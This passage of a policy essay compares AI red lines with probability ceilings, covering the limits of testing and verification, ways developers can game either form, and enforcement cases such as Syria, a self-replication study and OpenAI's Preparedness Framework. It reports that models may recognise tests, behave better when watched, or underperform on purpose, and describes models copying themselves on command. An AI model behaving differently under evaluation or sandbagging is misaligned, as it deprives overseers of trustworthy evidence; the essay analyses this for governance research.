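The 3/*n* rule assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use, which they rarely are. A million rewordings of one question provide much less information than a million different questions, and testers can't think of every situation in which a system might do harm.

Inspectors may also learn less from tests if models recognise them. In 2025 and 2026, researchers reported that advanced models can often tell when they are being tested, and that some behave better when they do. Suppose a model recognises 90 percent of an inspector's three million tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 300,000 tests are evidence of how it behaves in use, so the highest rate of bad behaviour she can't rule out rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000. If the model recognises every test, she has learned nothing about how it behaves when it thinks nobody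 is checking.

An inspector usually won't know what share of the tests the model recognised as tests. Some models write in their reasoning that they may be being tested, but a model that doesn't may still have recognised the test. The inspector could examine records of ordinary use instead, but she would need access to what users typed, and would mostly have to wait until the system is on the market.

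This problem is most serious for red lines on what a system tends to do. If a red line concerns an ability instead, a model that recognises a test can mislead the inspector only by doing badly on purpose. Testing has limits even without such deception. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, as saying that evaluations can't currently serve as a "certification" that a system is safe.

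### Ten quiet years

A period without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the probability of one was below a ceiling. If the yearly probability is *p*, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is (1 − *p*)^10, which falls below 5 percent only when *p* is above about 26 percent. Ten such years therefore rule out, at the 5 percent level, yearly probabilities above about 26 percent, but not 20 percent, which is 2,000 times a ceiling of 1 in 10,000.

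Supporting that ceiling from history alone would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe, and supporting Russell's looser limit on extinction would take about 300 million. Both figures assume that the risk stays constant, although the AI systems of the tenth year may have little in common with those of the first. People will also only ever observe a history without extinction, because nobody would survive to observe one.

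A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence than years without one, but it still wouldn't prove that the risk had been above the ceiling. Suppose the parties think there is a 90 percent chance that the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000 and a 10 percent chance that it is 1 in 100. After ten years without a catastrophe, they should lower their probability for the higher risk only to about 9 percent. If a catastrophe happens in the first year, they should raise it to about 92 percent.

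### Auditing the estimate

Inspectors can check much of the work behind a risk estimate. They can rerun the risk model, look for mistakes, find out who pays the assessors and confirm that the test scores come from the system the company sells. They can also measure some of the inputs. If an estimate depends on safeguards blocking 90 percent of attempts to get instructions for a pathogen, inspectors can make several hundred attempts and count how many are blocked.

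An assessor's record on more common events is also useful. If she gave a 10 percent chance to each of 200 unrelated events and 60 of them happened, her estimates are probably too low. But this doesn't work for very unlikely events. If she put the chance of each of 200 events at 1 in a million when it was really 1 in 10,000, there would be a 98 percent chance that none of them happened and her mistake went unnoticed.

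An audit might show that a risk estimate of 1 in 20,000 follows from the risk model and that everyone who supplied data was honest, but the estimate could still be wrong because the model may leave out the scenario that eventually happens.

### A limit of 150 kilotons

Even a limit on something physical can be difficult to verify. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons with an explosive yield above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Each country had to estimate the other's yields from seismic waves, often recorded thousands of kilometres away.

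According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, these yield estimates were usually said to be accurate to within a factor of two. If the estimate was 150 kilotons, the true yield would be between 75 and 300 kilotons in 95 cases out of 100. American analysts had calibrated their method for Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the seismic energy. The cold, solid rock under the main Soviet test site carried seismic waves better, so Soviet explosions looked larger than Nevada explosions of the same size.

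This led to years of accusations. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, complained in *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* that the Carter administration had introduced a correction for geology in 1977 that made tests once estimated at around 300 kilotons count as legal. In 1987, the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation". Evernden and Marsh (1987) replied in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* that the claims of cheating were wrong because they did not properly account for the geology.

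The Office of Technology Assessment sided with the defenders. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, but the same methods put about as many American tests over it. If a country tests at exactly 150 kilotons, about half of its tests will appear slightly too large. Statistical studies concluded that the Soviet results were consistent with compliance. But in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, the American negotiator Ifft writes that, as far as he knows, it is still unclear whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded the limit.

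The negotiators had expected some accidental breaches, because even weapon designers couldn't predict yields exactly. They agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would be a reason for consultations but not a violation. The parties to a probability ceiling could also agree to tolerate small breaches, but they would first need a way to recognise them.

Better measurement largely resolved the dispute. In 1988, each country let the other measure one of its explosions on site. In the American method, technicians lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and technicians could calculate the yield from the wave's speed to within a factor of about 1.3. Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification rules in June 1990, as the US Senate Intelligence Committee records, and the treaty entered into force that December, more than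 sixteen years after it was signed.

Even the old seismic method could have caught repeated cheating once analysts had corrected for the geology. If its remaining errors were random, a single 225-kiloton test would have had about a 1 in 8 chance of appearing legal, and five such tests about a 1 in 30,000 chance of all appearing legal.

None of these solutions works for the probability of an AI catastrophe. If one panel puts the yearly risk at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, inspectors can't measure the risk directly to see which is right. They can't calibrate the panels either, because there is no catastrophe with a known probability to test them on. Consulting more assessors would reduce random errors, but not a mistake they all share, such as ignoring the same route to disaster.

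### How small is zero?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 replaced the yield limit with a total ban on nuclear explosions. It has not entered into force, because several countries, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. A total ban avoids disputes about whether an explosion was 140 or 160 kilotons, but it has led to disputes about what counts as an explosion and whether anyone can detect a very small one.

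The treaty doesn't define "explosion", as the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis points out in NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026). American scientists set off explosives around nuclear material without starting a chain reaction, and the US government considers these tests legal. Lewis thinks Russia and China may read the treaty as allowing small chain reactions too.

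In February 2026, the US government accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Hansler and Atwood (2026), in *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*, report that the organisation set up to monitor the test ban detected no sign of one. But its network can only detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. The American official who made the accusation said that China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes, and that it muffles its tests by setting them off in large caverns. The Russian state agency TASS, in *US Department of State claims that Russia, China conducted nuclear tests*, reports that another US official later cited a magnitude 2.75 tremor recorded in Kazakhstan, which he said was not consistent with an earthquake. China called the allegations "outright lies".

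The treaty provides other ways to investigate, but only once it is in force. In the meantime, the United States is trying to improve its detection. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports an experiment that used ordinary explosives to imitate a muffled nuclear test.

The Office of Technology Assessment warned in 1988 that under any total ban, some nuclear tests would be too small to monitor with confidence. It argued that a ban could still be worthwhile if its benefits outweighed the importance of the undetected tests. That argument is harder to apply to AI, because a very small nuclear test has limited military value, while a self-replicating AI system that begins on a few computers might spread to others.

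### What inspectors could check today

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements focus on computing hardware, because training and running the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can count. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras in declared data centres if governments let them in.

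Finding undeclared data centres is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites can reliably find facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. They cite the research group Epoch AI, which located facilities holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips and traced 78 percent of the chips to their owners. Epoch looked only for large facilities, so a government could presumably find more. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of verification to fail as dangerous systems come to need less computing power.

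A ban on certain kinds of AI research would be even harder to verify this way. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models. Scher calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable". However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scales, so researchers trying to advance the frontier will often need more chips, which makes them easier to find.

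Inspectors also need to know what the declared chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware-based methods and finds that those a treaty most needs are the least mature. Cloud companies' billing records and rough monitoring of electricity use are ready now. Software can recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy when the data centre cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Chips that securely count their own calculations would take an estimated 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to become widespread.

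*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect raw evidence of how a group of AI chips was used, even if two countries don't trust each other's processors. Inspectors would still have to judge whether that use was legal, and the method doesn't help them find hidden chips.

People may be inspectors' best source of evidence for now. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. Three use hardware, and the other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence gathering. The methods that rely on people need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Scher estimates that there are tens of thousands of relevant researchers, few enough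 for inspectors to interview many of them.

A treaty could also give inspectors the right to visit any site at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention has such a rule, but no country has ever used it. If a government turns the inspectors away, the parties can treat the refusal itself as a violation, as Baker and colleagues suggest. They then wouldn't have to prove what was inside.

Finally, inspectors could confirm that a developer ran its declared safety test on the same model it released. Scher and Thiergart describe secure hardware that would run only code both sides had approved, without revealing the model to the inspectors. They expected basic versions soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a determined government. Even a confirmed result may be uninformative if the model detected that it was being tested.

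### What this means for the two forms

These methods support red lines more directly than ceilings, especially red lines on acts that involve a lot of computing. If a treaty forbids training runs above a certain size, inspectors can compare a country's chips with the work it declares and look for large undeclared data centres. The methods are less useful for red lines on behaviour, because inspectors can know exactly which model ran on which chips without knowing what it might do. They hardly help with most red lines on use, since the forbidden use may need very few chips.

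For a probability ceiling, inspectors can only make the inputs to the risk estimate more reliable. An assessor who knows how many advanced systems exist, who runs them and how they performed in authentic tests has a better basis for an estimate, but two honest assessors with the same information could still disagree by a factor of a thousand.

Negotiators might therefore prefer whatever inspectors can count, but a rule that is easy to verify may not prevent a catastrophe. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate problem that verification can't solve. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would regulate models starting anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 training operations, a 10,000-fold range. Inspectors might one day be able to verify any of these thresholds, but the parties still wouldn't know which of them, if any, marks the point where the danger begins.

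## How each form is gamed

A developer with a dangerous system can respond to either kind of limit without making the system much safer. Under a red line, it can do everything short of the forbidden act, split the act into parts that are each legal, or argue that the definition doesn't cover what it is doing. Under a probability ceiling, it can leave the system unchanged and lower the estimate of the risk.

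### Working around a line

States have long gamed each other's red lines. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) describes crises as contests in which one state draws lines and the other looks for ways to gain ground without crossing them. Often the second state uses a *fait accompli*, taking something quickly so that its opponent must either accept the loss or start a fight. In the Berlin blockade, one of the paper's cases, both sides avoided firing the first shot. In 1948, the Soviet Union closed the land routes to West Berlin but didn't attack the Western troops there. The Western powers flew supplies over the blockade, so the Soviet Union would have had to shoot down planes to stop them.

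Altman also collected data on land grabs since 1918 and found that two-thirds targeted a gray area, such as an ambiguous stretch of border or an island between two countries. This fits his argument that a state can take territory in a gray area with less risk of war. It doesn't prove that vague lines cause land grabs, because gray areas are also where two governments are most likely to believe they own the same land.

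In Altman's account, a red line invites this treatment if it is arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or unverifiable. AI red lines could have any of these weaknesses:

- **Arbitrary.** If a treaty bans training runs above 10^25 operations, a run 5 percent larger breaks it. Few governments would risk a crisis over the extra 5 percent, and the developer knows this.
- **Imprecise.** FPRI's *Persistent Problems with the Gray Zone and an Old Way Forward* (2019) contrasts the demilitarised zone in Korea, a line nobody can cross by accident, with the poorly marked border at Doklam in the Himalayas, where small incursions are common. "Substantial" help with a weapon is more like Doklam.
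- **Incomplete.** The Carnegie Endowment (2012) criticised the US government for singling out uranium enrichment above 90 percent in its warnings to Iran, because this gave the impression that it would tolerate work on warhead design. A ban on systems that copy themselves may likewise seem to allow one that talks an employee into copying it.
- **Unverifiable.** *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that the United States and China deter each other from dangerous AI development by threatening sabotage. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that the red lines in this scheme are unclear and that nobody could monitor them.

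Even a good red line can change behaviour in ways its drafters dislike. Maass (2025) observes that aggressors avoid crossing international law's relatively clear lines on armed force by using pressure short of war, and that many countries are now more likely to face such pressure than an invasion. The law may still have succeeded, since harassment is usually better than invasion. Similarly, a red line on AI has worked if developers stop just short of the forbidden capability and the serious danger begins only beyond it.

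Splitting a forbidden capability across several models is harder to excuse. Suppose a treaty forbids releasing a system that can guide a novice through the whole process of making a pathogen. A company could release three models that each help with a different part of the process. No single model would cross the line, but a user with all three would have the help the treaty was meant to prevent.

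*Salami Tactics* (2021) models a state's decision to expand through a series of small seizures. The tactic is most attractive when retaliation would be damaging, the victim is unlikely to reverse the gains, each seizure is easy, the state can calm fears about what it will take next, and there is more to take. AI development could meet most of these conditions. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, each release is easy, and there is always a better model to release next.

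### Just below the cut-off

If a rule has a numerical cut-off, researchers can sometimes measure how many people are avoiding it. French firms with 50 or more employees had to take on extra duties, such as setting up a works council. The economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found a pile-up of firms just below 50 employees, which economists call *bunching*, and a sharp drop in the number of firms at 50. Some firms did stay small, but later comparisons with payroll records suggest that others under-reported their staff. A cluster of AI systems slightly below a limit could likewise result from developers staying under it or from under-reporting.

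Cut-offs for computing power encourage the same behaviour, and some of the experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues called them gameable. This has already happened with American export controls. In October 2022, the US government restricted sales to China of AI chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the data rate cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The A800 could calculate as fast as the A100 but was legal to sell because it exceeded only the performance limit. The government closed this gap a year later by dropping the data-rate condition.

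A developer could get around a limit on training computation by stopping at 99 percent of the permitted amount and then improving the model by methods the rule doesn't count, such as letting it work longer on each answer.

### Lowering the estimate

Suppose a ceiling allows each AI system to add a yearly probability of catastrophe of 1 in 10,000, and that the most careful estimate for a company's new system is 10 in 10,000. The company could get the system approved in four steps:

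| Choice | What the company does | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Assumes that two safeguards fail independently, which halves the risk | 5 in 10,000 |
| Scenario | Leaves out theft of the system, which accounts for 40 percent of the remaining risk | 3 in 10,000 |
| Assessor | Hires someone who thinks attackers are half as likely to succeed | 1.5 in 10,000 |
| Baseline | Doesn't count the half of the risk that a rival's system already creates | 0.75 in 10,000 |

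The estimate is now 13 times lower, though the system hasn't changed. No single step lowers it by more than a factor of two, and the company could defend each one. It might say, for example, that its security is good enough to stop thieves. The company might even leave out a scenario by accident, since Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems.

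A company can greatly lower its reported risk just by choosing who assesses it. Suppose honest assessors are right on average but often wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If a company asks five of them and submits only the lowest estimate, that estimate will typically be about 14 times too low (assuming the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of one factor of ten). No one has to state anything false, though withholding the other four estimates may be dishonest.

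### What German banks reported

Banking regulators have tried relying on banks' own risk estimates. Banks must fund part of their lending with their shareholders' money, called capital, so they can absorb losses. Under the international Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needed. Supervisors had to approve every model.

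Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, examined how this affected the estimates. Of the 1,603 German banks in their sample, 45 adopted the new approach. They moved their loans over in batches as supervisors approved the models, so for several years each bank could have loans under both the new rules and the old ones. The banks reported default probabilities for both sets of loans, but these estimates affected their capital only under the new rules.

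Behn and colleagues used this to compare estimates for firms that had one loan under each set of rules. A firm that defaults on one loan generally counts as defaulting on all of them, so two banks that lend to the same firm are estimating the same probability. Yet for the same firm in the same year, the estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower when they determined how much capital the bank needed.

The estimates were also too low compared with what happened between 2008 and 2012:

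| Loans from the 45 banks | Average reported probability of default | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules (estimate doesn't affect capital) | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| New rules (estimate affects capital) | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| New rules, the quarter with the lowest estimates | 0.06% | 0.53% |

Among the loans that looked safest, defaults were almost nine times as common as the banks had reported. A low estimate also saved the most capital on these loans. For every €100 of unsecured lending in this group, the banks needed €1.90 of capital, but the actual default rate would have required €6.10. Across all the loans under the new rules, actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement for unsecured lending by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent.

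The banks seem to have known that these loans were risky, because they charged an average of 8.8 percent interest on them, against 7.9 percent on loans under the old rules. Banks that were short of capital also reported lower default probabilities for the same firm than better-funded banks did. Behn and colleagues don't accuse any bank of outright fraud, and they discuss a more innocent explanation. A bank whose model underestimates a firm's risk will tend to offer that firm the best terms and win its business, so the loans a bank makes will disproportionately be those whose risk its model underestimated. The researchers think the interest rates are evidence against this being the full explanation. Under either explanation, the banks had less capital than regulators intended.

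When banks moved an existing loan to the new rules, its estimate didn't fall noticeably, and supervisors could easily have spotted it if it had. The underestimation was worse for new loans, which had no earlier estimate to compare with. Auditors would have the same problem with a new AI system.

### When there are no defaults to count

Behn and colleagues could find the gap because loans default often. Their data included 237,985 observations of loans under the new rules. The banks' estimates implied about 4,200 defaults, but there were about 6,200. A regulator enforcing a ceiling on catastrophes would have no such record. Even if an estimate of 1 in 10,000 a year were nine times too low, as the estimates for the safest loans were, decades could easily pass without a catastrophe to reveal the error.

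Banking is the easier case in this respect, yet supervisors still didn't fix the underestimation while it was happening, and it appears in every year from 2008 to 2012. One reason may be that supervisors assessed the models one at a time, so they had far fewer defaults to learn from than the researchers did.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Many banks had more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters, and these models attracted little public attention. An official estimate that an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe would probably get much more scrutiny from journalists, rival companies and foreign governments. We also can't predict from the study how biased AI estimates would be. It shows that estimates can shift in favour of the people who make them, even under supervision. The bias could be much larger for AI, because honest experts disagree by far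 more than 29 percent.

A regulator could look for an equivalent of the interest rates, which supervisors couldn't see. A company that reports a tiny risk of theft but spends heavily to guard its model's weights may not believe its own estimate, although the spending could equally be why the risk is tiny. Internal forecasts and insurers' premiums might also be informative.

### A baseline that moves

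The last step in the invented company's approval used *marginal risk*, the risk that a system adds to what other systems already make possible. This is reasonable to measure, because if anyone can download a model that explains how to carry out a certain attack, withholding a second model that gives the same explanation protects nobody.

If every developer measures the risk it adds against the risk others have already created, each can truthfully say that it made things only slightly worse while the total risk grows large. Suppose the yearly risk from AI is 1 in 10,000, and each company may release a system that increases the current risk by no more than 10 percent. After 25 releases that each add the full 10 percent, the risk is 1.1^25 ≈ 10.8 times as high, or about 1 in 920.

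A large danger can also go unreported when companies report only marginal risk. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous systems. Releasing either one would create a 1 in 1,000 risk, and releasing the other as well would add nothing. If each company expects the other to release its system, each can report a marginal risk of zero. Both then release, and the world faces a 1 in 1,000 risk for which neither takes responsibility.

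Companies have written such comparisons into their policies. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework* to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first check that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, but this check has the same weakness if the baseline includes the rival's release.

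Comparisons with rivals can also raise standards. *Charbel-Raphaël's Shortform* reports that Anthropic's latest safety policy commits the company to match a competitor's efforts to reduce risk from highly capable models, and to delay deployment until it has done so. If several companies made and kept this promise, the standard would be set by the most careful of them, rather than by the most reckless company as under a marginal-risk rule.

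A treaty could stop the drift by fixing the baseline, for example at the systems available when it takes effect. The companies in the first example could then add only a set total amount of risk between them. But a fixed baseline becomes harder to use over time, because assessors have to imagine a world without any later systems. It also forbids some releases that wouldn't increase the risk. If a country outside the treaty publishes a dangerous model, a company in a member country couldn't offer a safer version of it, even though the danger already exists.

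### Which is easier to see and to fix

People can often see when a developer is gaming a red line. Nvidia sold the A800 openly, so anybody could compare its specifications with the rule. Outsiders can't make that comparison when the line is unverifiable and a company runs a forbidden system in secret. Gaming a probability ceiling is harder to see because a low risk estimate looks the same whether the system is safe or the assessor is biased.

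How much danger a red line can let through depends on how well it is drawn. If risk rises smoothly with capability, a system 1 percent short of the line is nearly as dangerous as one on it, but no more so. If the line is incomplete, a developer can comply with it and still do something worse that the drafters forgot to prohibit. A probability ceiling covers every route to the catastrophe, including those nobody listed, but in practice it restrains developers only as much as the risk estimates do, and those could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 without anybody noticing.

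Repairs are slow under both forms. The US government needed a year to close the A800 gap, and it was acting alone. Amending a treaty that requires consensus would need the consent of the country exploiting the gap. Correcting a risk estimate doesn't require an amendment, but companies that have built their business on the old figure will resist. Regulators finalised a package of corrections to the banking rules in 2017, ten years after Basel II took effect in Germany. In 2021, Behn and colleagues wrote that major jurisdictions had not yet implemented it and that bank lobbyists were pushing back.

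### Making evasion harder

Drafters can start by looking for ways to evade their own rule. Altman and Miller compare possible red lines for nuclear programmes, such as enriching uranium, building a weapon or testing one, by asking how far a country could advance under each while limiting its punishment. Negotiators could do the same for an AI treaty before signing it. But Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, argues that early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb focused too much on setting a red line, and that preferring tangible indicators can distract from the other country's goals.

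A *buffer zone* places the legal limit well short of the danger. If a model that scores 80 on some test could help a novice make a pathogen, the treaty might forbid releasing any model that scores above 60. Developers will then aim for 59, which does no harm if the margin is wide enough, but it may not be, because users can make a finished model more capable with better tools or instructions. The buffer also bans useful models that score 70, so companies will lobby to shrink it. A wide buffer doesn't make up for a vague line. FPRI notes that a large buffer separated Chinese and Indian troops around Doklam, whereas the armies in Korea are only 2.5 miles apart.

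Anti-splitting rules add up acts that belong together. The European Union's AI Act counts the cumulative computation used to train a model, so a company can't stay under its threshold by pausing halfway and calling the rest a new run. The revised American chip controls added a limit on performance relative to a chip's size, partly to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips. But it isn't always clear which acts belong together, as when a company improves a model that a foreign university has published. Counting the original developer's computation would put a hobbyist who makes a small change to a huge model over the threshold, while excluding it would let two cooperating developers divide the work between them to stay under.

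The obvious remedy for a ceiling is to use independent assessors. A treaty body could pay them from a common fund and assign them by lot, so that companies can't pick the lowest of five estimates. In banking, Behn and colleagues found less underreporting for firms that also had a rating from an external agency, which hints that outside opinions help, though only 0.1 percent of the firms had one. But they doubt that models provided by supervisors would have solved the problem, because banks would have adapted their behaviour to those models too. An AI developer could likewise train its system to do well on the tests the assessor is known to use.

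Penalties for biased estimates work badly when the event is rare. Suppose a company offers an assessor $1 million to report a risk of 1 in a million when she believes it is 1 in 10,000. If she pays a fine only when the catastrophe happens, the fine has to exceed $10 billion for her expected loss to outweigh the $1 million, and after a large enough catastrophe nobody would collect it. The treaty body could instead penalise errors in estimates it can check, such as how often safeguards block dangerous requests, but an assessor would then have a reason to be accurate about those and to slant the estimates it can't check.

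The parties could also limit the effect of bias by setting a minimum risk estimate, as the revised banking rules do for default probabilities. An AI treaty might treat every system above a certain level of ability as carrying at least a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk, even if the assessor's estimate is lower. This removes the reward for claiming a risk of 1 in a billion, but a system with a true risk of 1 in 1,000 could still be rated at the minimum.

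Publishing the assumptions behind an estimate would let outsiders notice when a company has left out theft or used its rival's system as the baseline. They could recalculate the estimate with their own assumptions, and regulators could compare a company's assumptions from year to year. But a full account of how terrorists might get past a system's safeguards would help terrorists, so the parties would have to keep some of the most important assumptions secret. A company that wants a lower estimate could make its most doubtful choices in those secret assumptions.

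## What happens after a limit is crossed

Some breaches will come to light despite attempts to game the limits. An inspector might prove that a company has released a forbidden system, or an honest panel might report that global risk exceeds the ceiling. The other parties then have to respond, and a developer deciding whether to risk a breach will consider how it expects them to respond.

### What makes a threat believable

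A threatened response is credible only if someone recognises that the limit has been crossed, the responder has decided in advance what to do, and carrying out the threat would leave the responder better off than backing down.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose a government threatens to stop selling chips to any country that breaks an AI treaty. Carrying out the threat would cost the government's own companies $20 billion in sales and prevent harm that the government values at $5 billion. Once a country has broken the treaty, the government would rather back down, unless doing so would itself cost more than $15 billion. The other country can work this out in advance, so it may not believe the threat.

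In *The Strategy of Conflict*, and later in *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling argued that a country can make a threat credible through commitment, by giving up some of its own freedom to back down. The few thousand American soldiers in West Berlin, for example, couldn't have stopped a Soviet attack, but their deaths in one would have made it hard for a president not to respond. Schelling also noted that a threat needs to come with a promise not to carry it out if the other side complies. If a country expects the same sanctions whether or not it shuts down a forbidden AI system, it has no reason to shut it down.

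The political scientist James Fearon described a more common kind of commitment in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). A leader who makes a public threat and then backs down may look weak or incompetent to voters. Fearon called this penalty an *audience cost* and argued that it makes public threats more believable than private ones, especially when they come from democracies, where voters can remove the leader.

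In a 2007 survey experiment, Michael Tomz found some support for the idea that leaders face audience costs, meaning public disapproval, when they back down from a threat. Americans disapproved more of an imaginary president who threatened to stop an invasion and then did nothing than of one who stayed out from the start. But Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard, who studied real crises, argued in 2011 that leaders usually avoid threats clear enough to trap them, and that voters care more about the policy than about consistency. Audience costs probably exist, but it would be risky for a treaty to rely on them.

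### Syria

The best-known red line of recent decades met few of these conditions. In August 2012, when a reporter asked about Syria's chemical weapons, President Obama said that seeing "a whole bunch" of them moved or used would cross a red line and change his calculus. He didn't specify how many weapons he meant or what he would do.

In June 2013, the White House concluded that Syrian forces had used the nerve agent sarin several times on a small scale, killing an estimated 100 to 150 people. It responded by increasing support for the opposition. On 21 August, a much larger sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus (1,429 by the American estimate). Obama prepared airstrikes, but the British Parliament voted against joining them, and he then decided to ask Congress for approval, which it looked unlikely to give. Before Congress voted, Russia proposed that Syria give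 up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and by June 2014 the last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals had left the country.

Two of Obama's former defence secretaries, Leon Panetta and Chuck Hagel, said the episode had damaged American credibility. Obama told *The Atlantic* in 2016 that he was proud of his decision. His defenders argue that the threat of airstrikes removed far more chemical weapons than airstrikes could have, which suggests that Syria and Russia still took the threat seriously. But Syria didn't give up all of its chemical weapons. A sarin attack in 2017 killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators held the Syrian government responsible. President Trump fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase within days, but this didn't prevent another deadly chemical attack a year later.

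Scholars also disagree about whether backing down in one crisis weakens later threats. Daryl Press, in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), found that leaders judged an opponent's threats by its power and interests in the current crisis rather than by its past behaviour. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo (2015) found that countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges. Russia annexed Crimea six months after Obama's decision, and critics often blame the decision, but the case can't settle the question because Russia had other reasons to want Crimea.

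Syria is clearer evidence about how to word a red line. Because Obama's line depended on the quantity of chemical weapons and named no response, it was unclear whether the early attacks crossed it and what to do about the large one. The settlement also relied on Syria having weapons to hand over. A company that has published a dangerous model's weights can't give them up in exchange for relief from sanctions.

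### The self-replication claim

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had crossed one of the Beijing red lines. Their paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), tested two models with public weights, one from Meta and one from Alibaba. The team connected each model to software that let it operate a computer and told it to copy itself. Meta's model produced a separate, running copy in five of ten trials, and Alibaba's did so in nine of ten.

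The dispute was mainly about whether this counted as crossing the limit. The researchers had ordered the copying, and the models' files were already on the machine. The models didn't have to steal their weights from a secure server, pay for computing power or survive attempts to shut them down. The UK's AI Security Institute later tested such steps separately in *RepliBench* (2025) and concluded that the five models posed no credible threat of self-replication, although they succeeded at many of the steps.

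Whether the models crossed the line may depend on the words "and assistance" in the Beijing wording. The models had an order but no help, so they seem to have crossed the Beijing line. The later version in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* requires authorisation, and the order arguably counts as that.

No government had adopted the Beijing red lines, and no institution had a duty to repeat the experiment, declare that a red line had been crossed, or respond if one had. Neither Meta nor Alibaba appears to have withdrawn its model, and withdrawal would have achieved little because the weights were already public.

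OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines autonomous replication much more narrowly. A model must also be able to survive, resist shutdown and acquire resources, among other things, to a degree that amounts to causing severe harm. OpenAI puts this ability in a research category because it considers its understanding of the threat immature. The only response the framework lists is to move the ability into the group of risks that OpenAI formally tracks, so the company's planned first step after a model replicated in this sense would be to change its policy.

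### OpenAI's promise to halt

The *Global Call* organisers cite a rule in the same framework as a red line already in operation. A model is at the *Critical* level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards.

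On paper, OpenAI's rule is much better than Obama's line because it defines the crossing and specifies a halt in response. But the halt ends once adequate standards exist, so the rule is a capability threshold rather than a red line in the strict sense. OpenAI hadn't written those standards when it published the rule. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the document, objected that the company hadn't yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

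In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply the rule to a model called Astra:

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it couldn't rule out that Astra was at the Critical level, and paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned run on hold, and said it would revise the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
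| 1 September | Placed Astra at the Critical level and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |

OpenAI's account of the last two steps, *Path to Astra* (2026), supports a case that the company complied. OpenAI had strengthened its security, monitoring and training before it made the designation. If those measures amounted to an adequate standard, the condition for ending a halt was already met, so no halt was due. OpenAI also restricted who could use Astra's strongest hacking abilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

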